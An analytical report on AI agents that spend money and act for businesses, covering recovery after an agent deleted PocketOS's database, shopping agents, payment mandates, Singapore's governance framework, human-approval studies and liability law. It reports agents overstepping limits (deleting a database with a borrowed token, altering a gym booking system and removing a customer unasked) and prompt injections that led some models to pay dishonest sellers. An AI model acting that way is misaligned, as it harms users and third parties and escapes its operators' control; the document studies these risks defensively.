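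A business has to keep running while its data is being recovered. PocketOS could rebuild bookings from traces in Stripe, calendars and inboxes, but the rental businesses that used it were doing this work while people waited at the counter. If each branch had received a nightly list of the next three days' bookings, with names, phone numbers and cars, its staff could have worked from paper on Saturday.

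The last part of the plan is rehearsal. Railway warns that "A backup you have never restored is unverified." In its drill, the owner restores a copy into a scratch database, compares the number of rows in each table with the live version, and records how long this took and how old the copy was. Those two figures are the firm's real recovery time and recovery point. The scratch database is on the same server as the live one, and the drill ends with a command to delete the scratch database, so the owner should not give this task to an agent with full access. A fuller rehearsal would also include the phone call to the hosting company, which in April took far longer than the technical work.

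### What undo cannot reach

Restoring the database on Sunday didn't help the people who had come for a car on Saturday. A perfect copy of data is as good as the original, but most of what an agent can damage can't be replaced with a copy. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, the company can ask the recipient to delete it, but it can't make them forget the list and can't prove that no copy exists. If an AI manager dismisses a worker by mistake, the owner can offer the job back, but by then the worker may have lost rent money or a reference, and may not want to return.

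Railway's 48 hours postpone a deletion rather than undo it, and deployers can postpone other actions in the same way. A program can hold an agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes, keep a dismissal as a draft until a manager has read the file, or hold payments to a new supplier until the next morning. The delay has to come before the money leaves, because a thief who has received a payment can move it on faster than the owner can complain to the bank.

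## Agents that spend their users' money

Private users now risk their own money on an agent's mistakes, mainly when they shop. Meta released its consumer agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by October, according to *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls shopping its top use. *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, a Chinese summary by 华尔街见闻 of his call with analysts, reports that more than a quarter of users place orders through Muse and that the average order is above $200. If that share applies to all 10 million people, and each buyer ordered only once, Muse has already spent more than $500 million. Demand was so high that Meta had to get the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits, according to *Mark Zuckerberg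 says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

OpenAI's Dots became available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in December, Forlini reports.

Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that few customers buy through outside shopping agents. Muse's figures are consistent with this, since two or three million buyers are a small share of American shoppers. But Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025, in a forecast Herrera cites, that agents will handle $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the total.

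### Whether an agent may enter the shop

Amazon has tried to keep other companies' agents out of its online store. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI startup whose web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. A browser can identify itself to websites with a short label, but Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal the agent, so Amazon could not easily block it.

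Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold and then canceled it on August 4. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the court reasoned that the hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization. It said that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person," and that Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so it is the user who accesses Amazon's store, with the Assistant's help.

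The judges also worried that, under Amazon's reading of the law, a customer who sent the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of helping Perplexity break into Amazon's computers. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, too. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, but the court considered this too abstract a threat to the store's reputation.

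The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, or whether a company with more control over its agent would itself count as entering the store. It also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. On September 10 the court let its decision stand, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals judges something that conflicted with information from Perplexity's own servers.

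That same weekend, Amazon began blocking Muse. Users saw a popup stating that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) lists security, privacy and transparency as Amazon's reasons. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta replies that Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

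Amazon has a commercial motive for complaining about hidden agents, since advertising brings it $68.6 billion a year and an agent can skip the ads. Herrera reports that by late November Amazon was negotiating with Meta over advertising and search results. The complaint is still reasonable. A store that can't tell an agent from a person can't ask for confirmation of an odd order, and it will have more trouble working out later who made the mistake.

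### What the user signs

Online card payments were designed for a person who looks at a checkout page and presses a button. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to replace that button press with evidence of the person's approval that can be used when they are absent. More than 60 companies backed it at launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal.

The evidence consists of mandates, which are digitally signed records. The user's phone holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature for a particular text. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the text has changed.

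Suppose a user wants running shoes for less than $120 and doesn't want to watch for a sale herself. Under the first version of AP2, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent turns her request into an Intent Mandate. This contains a description in ordinary language and an expiry time, and it can also name permitted shops or products and require that the goods be refundable. She reads it and signs it on her phone.
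2. The agent looks for shoes and shows the mandate to shops. A shop that is unsure whether its goods fit can insist that she come back and choose.
3. The shop draws up a cart with the exact item, price and delivery terms, and signs it. This commits the shop to sell on those terms.
4. If she is present, she reviews the cart and signs it too, which makes it a Cart Mandate with her direct approval. If she is absent, the agent goes ahead on the strength of the Intent Mandate.
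5. A Payment Mandate goes to the card network and her bank. It tells them that an agent was involved and whether she was there, so the bank can approve the charge, refuse it or ask her to confirm.

The shop can later prove that her key was used to approve a purchase of this kind, and she can prove what the shop promised to deliver. The bank can compare the two. AP2 leaves the question of who pays in a dispute to the card networks' rules and the law.

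Signing the cart is an approval step. The Intent Mandate is weaker because a model still has to interpret much of it. A bank's software can refuse a $130 charge but can't check whether shoes are "comfortable." Even the price limit can be ambiguous if it doesn't specify whether tax is included, since an 8% sales tax would bring a $118 pair to $127.44.

Many agents pay in other ways. Stripe leads in payments by agents such as Muse, and its lead worries the card networks, as Yang explains in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge*. A user whose agent fills in a checkout page may have only the chat and a receipt to show what she wanted.

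### A $118 pair of shoes in the wrong size

Now suppose the agent finds a pair for $118 on final sale, with no returns, and orders a size 9, but the user wears a 10. She paid by credit card, and the $118 includes tax.

If she reports the charge as unauthorized, her bank will probably reject the claim. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50, which would get her back at least $68. But the limit applies only when the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. She asked for shoes under $120, connected her card and received shoes.

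She can also dispute a billing error, such as goods not arriving as agreed, within 60 days of the statement, but here the shop sent exactly what the order specified. Another federal rule lets cardholders raise some complaints against a shop with the card issuer, but that helps only if the shop did something wrong. The card networks have their own procedure for reversing a payment, called a chargeback. A shop can usually defeat a chargeback over a refused return if it disclosed its no-returns policy before the sale. It is less clear whether the policy counts as disclosed if only software read it, since the networks' rules are written for human customers.

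A debit card would not help her. The federal rules on electronic transfers protect consumers when someone else takes money from their account without actual authority. Under the official commentary, however, a consumer who gives her card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable for what they spend, even beyond what she allowed, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. If a court treated the agent like that relative, she might have to pay even for a $400 pair. If it followed the Ninth Circuit and called the agent a tool, it would treat her as having made the transfer herself, so the protection would probably not apply. The Ninth Circuit was interpreting a hacking law, though, and expressly declined to settle other questions.

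She would have a better case if a thief had used prompt injection to make the agent pay for shoes that didn't exist. The rules protect a consumer when a thief obtains her card details by fraud and uses them. But here the thief never had the details and only misled the software that did. A bank could argue that the payment still came from a tool she had authorized, and it isn't clear under the rules whether the bank would be right.

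The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. Its official comments explain that the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine." A user whose agent orders shoes from a seller's automated system has therefore bought them, even if she never reviewed the order.

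The same act lets an individual cancel a mistaken order if the seller's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if she reports it promptly, returns the goods as the seller asks and has not benefited from them. The drafters had in mind a person who types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's website. Here the user's own software made the mistake, which the rule does not clearly cover. That leaves the general law of mistake, under which one party's error usually doesn't release it from a contract unless the other party had reason to know of the error or enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A court is unlikely to find it unconscionable to hold the user to a $118 purchase of shoes.

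What the shop had reason to know depends on the mandate, so its wording could decide the dispute.

| What she signed | The shop's offer | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Running shoes under $120 | Fits the mandate | The user |
| The same, in size 10 | Wrong size | Unsettled: the shop could have seen the mismatch, but the agent accepted it |
| The same, refundable only | Final sale, which the mandate rules out | Probably the shop |

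In the first case, she could try to recover the money from the agent's provider, but consumer software usually comes with terms that limit such claims. Many courts also don't award damages in negligence for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. Few people would go to court over $118 anyway. She will more likely sell the shoes, and if she gets $70 for them, the mistake has cost her $48.

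A buyer in the EU or the UK would do much better, because consumers there can return most goods bought online within 14 days, whatever the shop's policy. The wrong size would cost her at most the postage. The right exists because online buyers can't inspect goods before paying, but it also helps a buyer who didn't see the web page.

A signed mandate therefore protects the user when an agent exceeds her limits, but it can hurt her when the agent makes a bad purchase within them. It proves only what she authorized, so in the case in the first row of the table, it is the shop's best evidence against her.

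### Agents that bargain with other agents

To test how well agents buy, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. Each customer agent had a list of requirements and shopped for either a restaurant meal or home-improvement work from businesses with different offerings and prices. It could search, send messages, receive proposals and pay. The researchers scored the results by the value customers got minus what they paid.

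The agents strongly tended to take the first offer, so in every model tested, replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, the customers' total score fell from about 2,000 to 1,400 with OpenAI's GPT-5, and from about 1,800 to 600 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

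This bias encourages sellers to spend money on faster replies instead of improving what they sell. It may be fairly easy to correct. A program could collect offers for ten minutes, then show them to the model together in random order. The customer would rarely mind the wait.

The researchers also had some sellers invent awards and crowds of happy customers, spread alarming stories about rivals, or plant prompt injections in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics. The most vulnerable models were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, which sent all their payments to the dishonest sellers when exposed to the injections. These models are now old, and newer ones may resist such tricks better, but a seller can test a thousand variants on a copy of the customer's agent before using one on a real buyer. By contrast, reporters who wanted free snacks from the Wall Street Journal's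 vending machine had to experiment on the live machine to find forged minutes that worked.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy, and an agent then negotiated for each of them on Slack without checking back with them. The agents agreed on 186 deals, together worth a little over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

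That was one of four versions of the market that Anthropic ran in parallel. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Opus earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. One lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

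The participants didn't notice the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Each person saw only the price their own agent had reached, so someone who got $35 for a ruby had no reason to suspect that another model would have got $65.

The participants were colleagues trading secondhand goods, with little reason to deceive one another, and both models came from the same developer. Strangers might bargain harder, but most purchases through Muse are probably from shops with fixed prices, where an agent can't haggle. The average deal was worth a little over $20, so the advantage of about $2.50 was roughly 12%, but it would be wrong to apply that percentage to Muse's $200 orders. When prices are fixed, a weaker agent would harm the user by choosing a worse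 product or missing a cheaper shop, which is even harder for the user to notice.

Users often can't choose the model either. Forlini reports that in November, OpenAI began routing different Dots tasks to different models that use less computing power than its most powerful one. The company says that its newest models do better on demanding tasks while producing less text, so using less computing power may not make the results worse. Subscribers can't easily check this for a particular purchase.

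The developer's interests may also differ from the user's. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov. This would give Meta less reason to build an agent that recommends that users wait or keep what they have. If the fee varied between shops, Meta would also have a reason to favor those that pay more. A user could test for this by giving the same request to another company's agent and comparing the results, if the shops allow both agents.

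## Singapore's framework for AI agents and the limits of human approval

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on January 22, 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry, MDDI, describes the framework as the world's first comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

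The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the framework and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The new version, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), adds case studies, a discussion of the risks of several agents working together, and ways to check that human approvers are still paying attention.

### What a firm that pays invoices would have to do

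A hypothetical wholesaler receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to pay them. The agent would compare each invoice with the purchase order and delivery record, then send the money.

The first of the framework's four parts is to limit the risk before the agent goes live. The wholesaler would ask how much damage a mistake could do and how likely one is. Paying invoices is risky on both counts because payments are hard to reverse, the agent handles confidential data, and it reads documents from outsiders, any of which could contain a prompt injection. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing those limits with access controls instead of prompts. The wholesaler's agent might therefore be allowed to pay bank accounts already on file, but not to change the account details.

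IMDA's case studies include Dayos, a Singapore software company that sorts its internal IT requests by risk. An agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The wholesaler could sort its invoices the same way, here with invented amounts:

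| Invoice | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Known supplier, matches the order and delivery, under $500 | Pay it; staff check a sample every two weeks |
| Known supplier, but $500 or more, or something doesn't match | Prepare the payment; a clerk approves or rejects it |
| New supplier or new bank details | Nothing; a clerk calls the supplier on a number from an earlier order or contract |

However, Dayos fully automates only what it can undo, and the wholesaler can't count on getting a payment back. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need human approval, but it also describes agents that need approval only above a set amount, which the firm has to choose.

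Making humans accountable means deciding in advance who is responsible for what. The wholesaler's directors would set the limits on the agent's use, a product team would build and test it, a security team would try to break into it, and the clerks would report its faults. If an outside vendor supplies the agent, the contract should cover security, performance and data protection. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the payment. IMDA also wants firms to audit the approvers by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they decide.

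The closest example of technical controls is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the HR director issues a signed credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware keeps salaries and bank details out of the model's record and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. The wholesaler's finance director could sign a similar credential for each month's suppliers, but, like a shopper's mandate, it would not stop a mistaken payment within the limit. The wholesaler should also test the agent repeatedly on faulty and malicious invoices, start with a few suppliers, and review the system whenever the model changes.

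User responsibility covers the people who deal with the agent. Suppliers who write to it should learn at the start that it is software and get the name of a human to contact. Accounts staff need training in its typical mistakes and must remember how to pay invoices without it. IMDA warns that people may lose that skill, which would be a problem whenever the agent is down.

The advice is sensible, but most of the evidence for it comes from companies describing their own systems. Terminal 3, for instance, sells data privacy technology. The case studies show what a firm can set up, but they rarely report how many errors got through.

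### Tracing a payment to a person

If the agent sends $4,200 to the wrong supplier, the wholesaler starts looking for who is responsible in the payment system's log, which shows whose digital key authorized the transfer. The key identifies the agent if no other agent holds it. A central register shows what the agent had permission to do and who answers for it. A separate record shows which manager delegated that authority, and the agent's own log contains the invoice and any approval from the clerk.

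IMDA recommends most of these links. Each agent should have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and the firm should record whether the agent was acting on its own or for a particular user. The agent's authority should expire, and the agent should not be able to pass it on. As a rule, a manager should not be able to give an agent more access than she has. But IMDA lets a firm tie an agent's identity to a department or even a supervising agent rather than a person. The wholesaler would do better to put one employee's name beside every entry.

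Tracing fails when agents share or borrow access tokens. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token its owner had created for another purpose, so a log of tokens alone would have pointed to the owner. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems also don't work well for agents that start other agents or work for several people with different permissions.

Even a perfect record of an agent's actions may lead to the wrong explanation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they correctly attribute every action to a trusted agent, but they don't show that somebody else was directing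 it.

### Two other approaches

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote that guidance with the US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They are more cautious than Singapore and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that rules out the wholesaler's plan. For firms that go ahead anyway, the guidance has stricter rules on identity. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register, and agents should prove their identity again before every privileged action. Agents should also be unable to alter their own logs. High-stakes actions should require agreement among several agents as well as a human's approval.

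The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (May 2026) proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a single record of what an agent may do in a particular deployment, under which conditions and under whose oversight. The same agent can have a narrow profile in accounts and a wider one in customer service. Duet, in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, explains that a firm can widen the profile as the agent proves reliable, or narrow it if the agent misbehaves.

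Duet, who works at the Forum, blames the failures of Andon Labs' AI managers, Mona and Luna, on unclear boundaries, vague goals and too little oversight. These causes explain some of the failures. A profile could have capped Mona's spending on supplies, but not made up for Mona's lack of common sense.

The wholesaler could use the World Economic Forum's profile to record the limits it chooses with the help of Singapore's framework. The security agencies disagree with both documents about whether it should start using an agent at all. Their caution seems right for a new supplier's first payment of $50,000, but excessive for a $40 stationery bill that matches its order. A firm that follows only the profile could also miss a risk that isn't visible in any single record, because the Forum warns that many of a company's agents may run on the same model and so share its weaknesses.

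### How well people approve

All this guidance relies on a person to read what the agent is about to do and stop it if the action is wrong. IMDA's main worry about this person is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well for a while.

Anthropic tested human approval directly, though in programming rather than payments. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it took most actions. For the study reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request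 came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The testers were working in a practice environment, so a clerk who would have to explain a missing $40,000 may well be more careful than they were. But even if she caught four times as many bad requests as they did, she would still miss nearly half. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison notes that this still lets 11% through, but he agrees that people who must click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe.

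In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That alone proves little, because most of the requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Some of these rejections are probably requests for changes, but a plan is also easier to judge than a single command in the middle of a job. The wholesaler might get better decisions by showing its clerk one list of the day's payments, with the unusual ones at the top, than by interrupting her for each invoice. Fewer interruptions would not be enough on their own, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

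Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Users will soon turn off an approval step that annoys them enough, unless an administrator locks it.

These figures also cast doubt on one of IMDA's ways to audit approvers, which is to treat a clerk who rarely overrules the agent as someone who may be approving without reading. If 20 of the wholesaler's 1,000 invoices are wrong, a careful clerk who rejects only those 20 has the same rejection rate as a careless one who rejects every fiftieth invoice and probably catches none of the wrong ones. The wholesaler would learn more by copying Anthropic's method. Each month it could slip in a few false invoices that the system can't pay and count how many the clerk stops.

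### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent without approving every action, as long as they are able to step in when it matters. Its evidence comes from a study of real use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone interrupts it.) The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention.

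Anthropic's data on interruptions doesn't show that users intervened in time. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody has tested users who watch an agent with the dangerous command that Anthropic's testers saw, so watching and approving haven't been compared directly. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it.

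The company concludes from these results that governments should not require a human to approve every action. It sells agents, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the testers' poor record also supports it. However, monitoring is too slow to stop a mistake like the PocketOS deletion. The wholesaler could make monitoring work by holding routine payments overnight and requiring human approval only for the few that are large or unusual.

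The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still recommends that a human review, approve and monitor what agents do. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes the incident that prompted this advice. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The user had asked for a booking but had not approved either step. Approval might well have helped here if the request had mentioned the other customer, but the user would also have approved a request that said only "Book the class?"

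### What the White House accord adds

Singapore's framework is mainly for deployers, while an American agreement covers the companies that supply them. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and give their boards a role in oversight.

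The accord, like Singapore's framework, is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. In early December, the companies and the government's AI task force set a deadline of December 31 for hiring the auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by the boards are due in January. The companies may therefore hire the auditors before anyone has settled the standards those auditors are supposed to check.

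Outside auditors are still better than having a company check only itself, which Singapore's framework would allow the wholesaler to do. But the six companies will choose and presumably pay their own auditors, who will have some reason not to upset them. Financial auditors have the same problem, and they at least have detailed standards to point to.

An auditor at a developer might discover that a model tends to use any password it finds, and fixing the model would protect thousands of deployers. The same auditor would never see that one wholesaler had let its agent change suppliers' bank details. The wholesaler can correct those permissions but can't retrain the model, so the developer's promises and the deployer's each cover faults that the other's would miss. A supplier whose money went to the wrong account can't enforce either set of promises and has to rely on the law.

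## Laws that reject "the AI did it" as a defence

The wholesaler's unpaid supplier has a simple claim, because sending money to the wrong account doesn't settle an invoice. Other claimants usually have to show that the company behind the agent did something wrong, and the company may argue that no human made the decision. California has barred that defence in civil cases since January 2026. A Canadian tribunal rejected a version of it in 2024, in a dispute over an airline's chatbot.

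### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto after Moffatt's grandmother died. The website's chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket, even if they had already traveled. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused the discount.

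Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online tribunal for small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, most of it the difference in fares. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," which he called "a remarkable submission." He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another.

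The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It does not bind other courts, and the "separate legal entity" theory is Rivers's reconstruction of an argument that Air Canada never explained. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not submit them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they protected it.

Moffatt had lost only money, but negligent misrepresentation is an exception to the usual rule against damages for pure economic loss. It covers people who reasonably relied on what a business carelessly told them, so it applies more readily to a chatbot that gives bad advice than to an agent that deletes a file.

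### California's AB 316

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in its defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The rule applies to the developer, to a company that adapts the model, and to the deployer. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm as a reason for the law, but the law's definition of AI is broad enough to include an agent that pays invoices.

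A defendant in a negligence case can sometimes escape liability because someone else's independent act came between the carelessness and the harm. A company might argue that its AI agent's action was such an act. The law firm Baker McKenzie reads AB 316 as rejecting the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability.

Other defenses remain. Suppose the owner of a cabin at Lake Tahoe lets an agent control the heating. One January night the agent turns the heating off to save money, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water does $30,000 of damage to the neighbor's half of the building. The owner can't argue that the agent did it on its own, but she could still argue that:

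- the pipe was already cracked and would have burst anyway (causation);
- nobody could have expected an agent that had run the heating safely for two years to turn it off in a frost (foreseeability);
- the agent's developer, or a neighbor who ignored a leak alarm, should bear part of the cost (comparative fault).

AB 316 doesn't create a duty to pay, so the neighbor must also prove that the owner was careless, for example by showing that she hadn't set a minimum temperature that the agent couldn't override.

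The foreseeability defense could let defendants make much of the banned argument anyway. "The agent did it by itself" and "nobody could have known the agent would do it" rest on the same evidence of surprising behavior, and a competent lawyer will choose the second wording. Lawmakers knew that the bill might affect other defenses. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence defendants could still present. Another law firm, Baker Botts, calls the ban "narrow but targeted," which seems right. The ban stops a company from blaming its software, so the dispute becomes what the company should have expected and prevented.

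### The EU's Product Liability Directive

If the cabin were in Austria, the neighbor might not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, and it counts software as a product. Its preamble includes software that people use over the internet, which is how they use most AI models. The rules apply to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the old directive from 1985. Courts may have to settle when an updated AI service counts as a new product.

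Only natural persons can claim, so companies can't. They can claim for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes.

Compensation covers the financial losses that result from such damage, but a person who has lost only money has no claim under the directive. The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. A laptop used for both work and personal purposes is covered, but a file used for both apparently is not. Even under these rules, the law professor whose lecture notes Claude deleted would have no claim for the notes.

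The neighbor would claim against the manufacturer, here the developer of the agent or of a defective component such as the model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the neighbor can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. A cabin owner who only uses the agent is not a manufacturer, so any claim against her falls under ordinary Austrian law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The neighbor has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard for someone who has never seen the agent's records. The directive makes it easier in several steps:

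1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the thermostat's readings from that night. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
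3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. A burst pipe is typical of heating that fails in a frost.
4. If the case is still too complex for her to prove after disclosure, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that what she can't prove is likely.

The developer can rebut each of these presumptions, but an outsider's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the developer owes. If the agent had a defect that let an attacker's prompt injection turn off the heating, the developer would still owe the neighbor the full amount. The developer also can't limit its liability to her by contract.

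A developer's best defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This brings a form of foreseeability back into strict liability. The test is demanding, though, because it does not depend on what the particular developer knew. A developer could hardly use the defence for a fault already described in published research. Member states may also remove it for specific categories of products, if they can justify this in the public interest.

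### Who could have recovered the PocketOS losses

Neither law would have helped much after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, because nobody was hurt and nothing physical broke. Most of the harm was lost money, and contracts govern most claims for lost money between businesses.

Software vendors usually cap their liability in those contracts, often at the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Many contracts also exclude lost profits and lost data. AB 316 doesn't affect a cap, because a vendor that relies on one isn't blaming the AI. Courts may refuse to enforce a cap if the vendor caused the harm deliberately, and some also refuse if the vendor was grossly careless, but an ordinary design mistake probably isn't enough.

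The table applies these rules to PocketOS, to a rental company that used its software, and to a driver whose booking had vanished. It is based on typical contract terms, not the actual ones, and the last column shows what the EU directive would add if it applied.

| Claimant | From its own supplier | From companies further up the chain | Under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Damages up to the cap, less if its own mistakes contributed | Doubtful, since courts disagree on whether lost data is property damage | Nothing, because it is a company |
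| Rental company | Damages up to PocketOS's cap | Probably nothing, because it lost only money | Nothing, because it is a company |
| Driver | A refund and perhaps the extra cost of another car | Probably nothing, because the driver lost only money | Nothing, because there was no injury, damaged property or loss of the driver's own data |

The driver has the easiest claim because they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A rental company that promised a car for Saturday has broken its contract if it has no car. The company's terms may limit what it owes, but consumer law may override terms that are too one-sided.

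The caps then determine how the loss is divided. In an invented but realistic example, 200 drivers each pay $150 more for a car elsewhere, and their rental company reimburses them, at a cost of $30,000. The rental company pays PocketOS $500 a month, so a cap of 12 months' fees lets it recover $6,000. PocketOS pays the vendor at fault $200 a month and can recover $2,400 under the same kind of cap. The rental company is left with $24,000 of the loss, PocketOS with $3,600 and the vendor with $2,400. The vendor could most easily have prevented the deletion, but it pays the least, and it would pay no more if ten rental companies had the same claim against PocketOS.

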